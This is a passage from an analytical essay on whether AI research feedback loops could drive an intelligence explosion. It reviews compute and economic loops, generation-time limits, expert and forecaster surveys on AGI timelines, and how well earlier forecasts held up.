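To make software progress 2.5 times faster through labour alone, labour has to grow 5.3-fold. If research compute grows by the same factor as labour, each needs to grow only 2.5-fold. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but training compute is different from research compute. After allowing for research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

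This distinction is crucial for self-sustaining acceleration because extra chips are an outside input. Even if METR is right about the doubling, a loop well below the threshold could have produced it with a growing budget. Progress that sped up while research compute stayed flat would be much stronger evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have also tried to estimate the loop. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that this makes an explosion less likely. It does, but $r$ can still be far above 1 in a field where research effort has to keep rising, as with Moore's law.

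### Loops that include money and chips

Better AI also earns more revenue, which developers can spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these economic loops add to the strength of the software loop. If software contributes 0.56, the economic loops need to contribute another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Nobody has measured the economic loops well. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, but investors rather than customers pay for most of the spending. In the wider economy, a survey of more than 5,000 executives found that about nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

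Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone from one that also needs AI to design better chips and one that needs AI to build more chip factories as well. Acceleration could therefore happen even if the software feedback loop is too weak by itself. Acceleration that depends on hardware would take longer to begin, since a developer can try a new training method in days or weeks but a chip factory takes years to build.

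### The time each generation takes

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, although a developer has to finish a better system before that system can help build the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one such cycle takes. He shows that capability can't go to infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

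If $\beta = 0.5$ and the first doubling takes a year, the eighth takes about a month and the eighteenth about a day. But large training runs last for weeks or months, and experiments take time however capable the researcher is. If no doubling could take less than a month, growth would become exponential after the eighth, with a 4,096-fold improvement every year. Such a limit would rule out infinite growth in finite time, but not an extremely fast transition.

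Ord also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite on every date. Suppose that each generation takes three months and multiplies efficiency by 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. After two years, the total improvement is $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, compared with 256 if every generation had only doubled it. Even this growth would require each generation to produce a larger proportional gain than the last, in a field where researchers find the easiest ideas first.

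## What experts and forecasters expect

Data on AI's feedback loop are so scarce that many people rely on what experts expect. Surveys of experts ask very different questions, though people often cite them as if they all measured belief in AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked its community about current methods. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI venues when machines would outperform human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel that includes "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked about consciousness.

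| Survey | Respondents and date | Question | Main or median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | up to 475 people, published March 2025 | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" yield AGI? | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | 1,714 AI authors, October 2023 | When could unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | even odds by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | 774 AI authors, October 2023 | When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers? | even odds by 2116 |
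| Forecasting Research Institute | expert panel, April–May 2026 | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists? If so, when? | 80%; if so, 2050 |
| Caviola and Saad | 67 experts, February–March 2025 | Are computer systems with subjective experience possible in principle? | 90% |

### Doubts about current methods

The 475 respondents to the AAAI survey chose which topics to answer, so the 76% result may not describe all of them, although people usually quote it that way. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on embodied AI. If the AGI questions drew similar shares, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches.

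Even at face value, the result is about whether one approach will be enough. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. Symbolic programs also run on digital computers. According to the chapter on embodied AI, there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building agents with human-level performance. In another survey of researchers, which Tech Brew (2025) reported a month later, 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The majority views in the two surveys are compatible.

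In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, that needing a new paradigm might not delay AGI much. In his account, the best-known sceptics don't reject all current methods. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but not language models, and Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander therefore asks how long another breakthrough of that size would take.

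He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. If the last breakthrough was $T$ years ago, one version of the law that fits his figures gives the chance of still waiting after another $t$ years as

$$\frac{T}{T+t}.$$

The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010.

| Size of breakthrough | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
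|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer ($T = 9$) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning ($T = 16$) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander stresses the first column because even people who expect language models to be enough often predict a wait of about that long. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AGI is safely far off because it needs a new paradigm. But the same formula also gives the last column, a one in four chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years. The rule also covers only the next breakthrough, and AGI might need several. Alexander expects progress to be faster than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI systems will increasingly help them.

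He also argues that developers have little reason to gamble on new methods while scaling still works. If it stopped working, they would try the proposals they already had, and they would have enough computing power to scale up a good one quickly. He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up. This seems plausible if the new method is close to ready, but it is less reassuring if nobody has had the missing idea yet.

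The researcher Steven Byrnes holds roughly that view. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that AGI will come from an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and cites the human brain as proof that it exists. He therefore doubts that language models will lead to AGI. Readers of Astral Codex Ten debated another of his arguments, that no amount of further training can turn a system that learned by imitation into one that keeps learning. One reader replied that models have long been trained in other ways too, and suspected that the main obstacles to continual learning were now cost and convenience. Another thought that an agent needing 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task, where a person needs five or ten, would be useless at work.

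One LessWrong user, in *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), does not expect transformers to become transformative AI but still expects such AI in 2 to 10 years. The user thinks better language models will speed up the search for the transformer's replacement.

### What the forecasts imply about the four claims

None of these surveys included a direct question about whether a program could be generally intelligent, but the Forecasting Research Institute's came closest. Its panel considered a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. Such a system is possible only if the computability, hardware and search claims are all true, so a person who gives it an 80% chance before 2100 should give each claim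 at least 80%. The other 20% could reflect doubts about computers, but it could equally reflect fear of a war or a ban, or doubt that the panel would ever agree.

The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which has a median forecast probability of 80%. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 under this assumption gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050, which rises to 50% only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave the same 80% probability and, under the same assumption, a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

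The dates that Grace's team found are worse evidence on computability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, and this type of curve always reaches 100% eventually, so the average can't reflect the opinion that machines will never match people. In July 2025, Grace replied to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* (AlexChalk, 2025) that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, but the version of the team's paper published that October still used answers from 2023.

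Grace's team also asked respondents to assess the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave it an "even chance" of being broadly correct. On separate questions, the median chance of a dramatic acceleration in technology was 20% within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and 80% within thirty years. For AI vastly better than people at all professions, the medians over the same periods were 10% and 60%. So AI researchers who expect human-level machines still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

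Sixty percent of respondents said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17% said the first half. This doesn't show that returns were rising, because the money and computing power going into AI were also growing.

Caviola and Saad asked the only question about what is possible in principle, but their 90% figure concerns digital minds, which they defined as computer systems with subjective experience. Someone could expect programs to do every office job while thinking that none will ever feel anything, and a conscious program might not be very clever. The respondents also separated the two, as 89% thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. They rated brain simulations the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience, but expected machine learning to produce the first digital mind.

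### How earlier forecasts fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports, both groups badly underestimated AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
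|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four separate failures would be. Improvements in language models drove all four results, so a forecaster who was wrong about language models would have missed every one. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50.

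Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and individuals did no better than simple rules that predict no change or extend the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts but still didn't beat extending the trend. This supports Alexander's advice to extrapolate from current scaling, at least over a few years. He adds in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that we can know a trend must flatten eventually without knowing when. An engineer could have calculated that ramjets max out at around 3,500 km/h, but nobody knows enough about intelligence to calculate a similar limit for AI.

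AI researchers have also underestimated the pace of progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, those surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, though it could arguably do so in 2023. In Grace's surveys, the date by which researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier in the next survey, after ChatGPT came out. But researchers have not always erred in the same direction. For 15 of 18 specific milestones in the 2016 survey, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had.

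More recent forecasts also became outdated quickly. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. By late 2026, OpenAI's system had produced its Navier–Stokes result, which concerns one of those problems.

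People with shorter timelines have made better short-term forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey whose participants were about right on 2025 benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. Their median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their short-term accuracy is weak evidence for that date, because short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, and predicting a benchmark score a year ahead is very different from predicting when AGI will arrive.

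### Wording, self-selection and company leaders

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines matching people at every occupation is 69 years later than the date for every task, though the two should be nearly the same achievement. Grace's team can't fully explain the gap, but the questions differed. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking about a job like surgeon may have made full automation seem harder.

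A smaller change in the question's wording also affected the forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, which they put 17 years away on average. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied an average of 34 years. Because the average depends so much on phrasing, it is a poor guide to whether AGI will arrive in 2040 or 2060, but both sets of answers imply that most AI researchers consider AGI possible.

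Survey forecasts also depend on who responds. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. But Walsh notes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI authors. The conference group was also the most likely to respond. Caviola and Saad warn that their own sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important. This kind of bias is less of a concern for Grace's team, who had a much larger sample and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Surveys of AI researchers still tend to leave out people who think machine intelligence is impossible, because they seldom choose that career.

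Company leaders warn that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is imminent. Murphy and colleagues report that the great majority of forecasts from the panel they surveyed predict much slower progress.

These leaders also have companies to promote. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) cites a warning in *The Economist* that marketing may partly motivate the boldest predictions about AI. That is a reason to discount the leaders' predictions, but their record is better than this motive suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Something they promised in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd found that his own forecasts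 from March 2025 had also underestimated progress.

Leaders of AI companies may forecast well because they see unreleased models and decide what their companies build next. Those advantages help most with forecasts a year or two ahead. They help much less with predicting whether anyone will soon solve the remaining problems, and people who have staked their careers on success are not neutral about that question.
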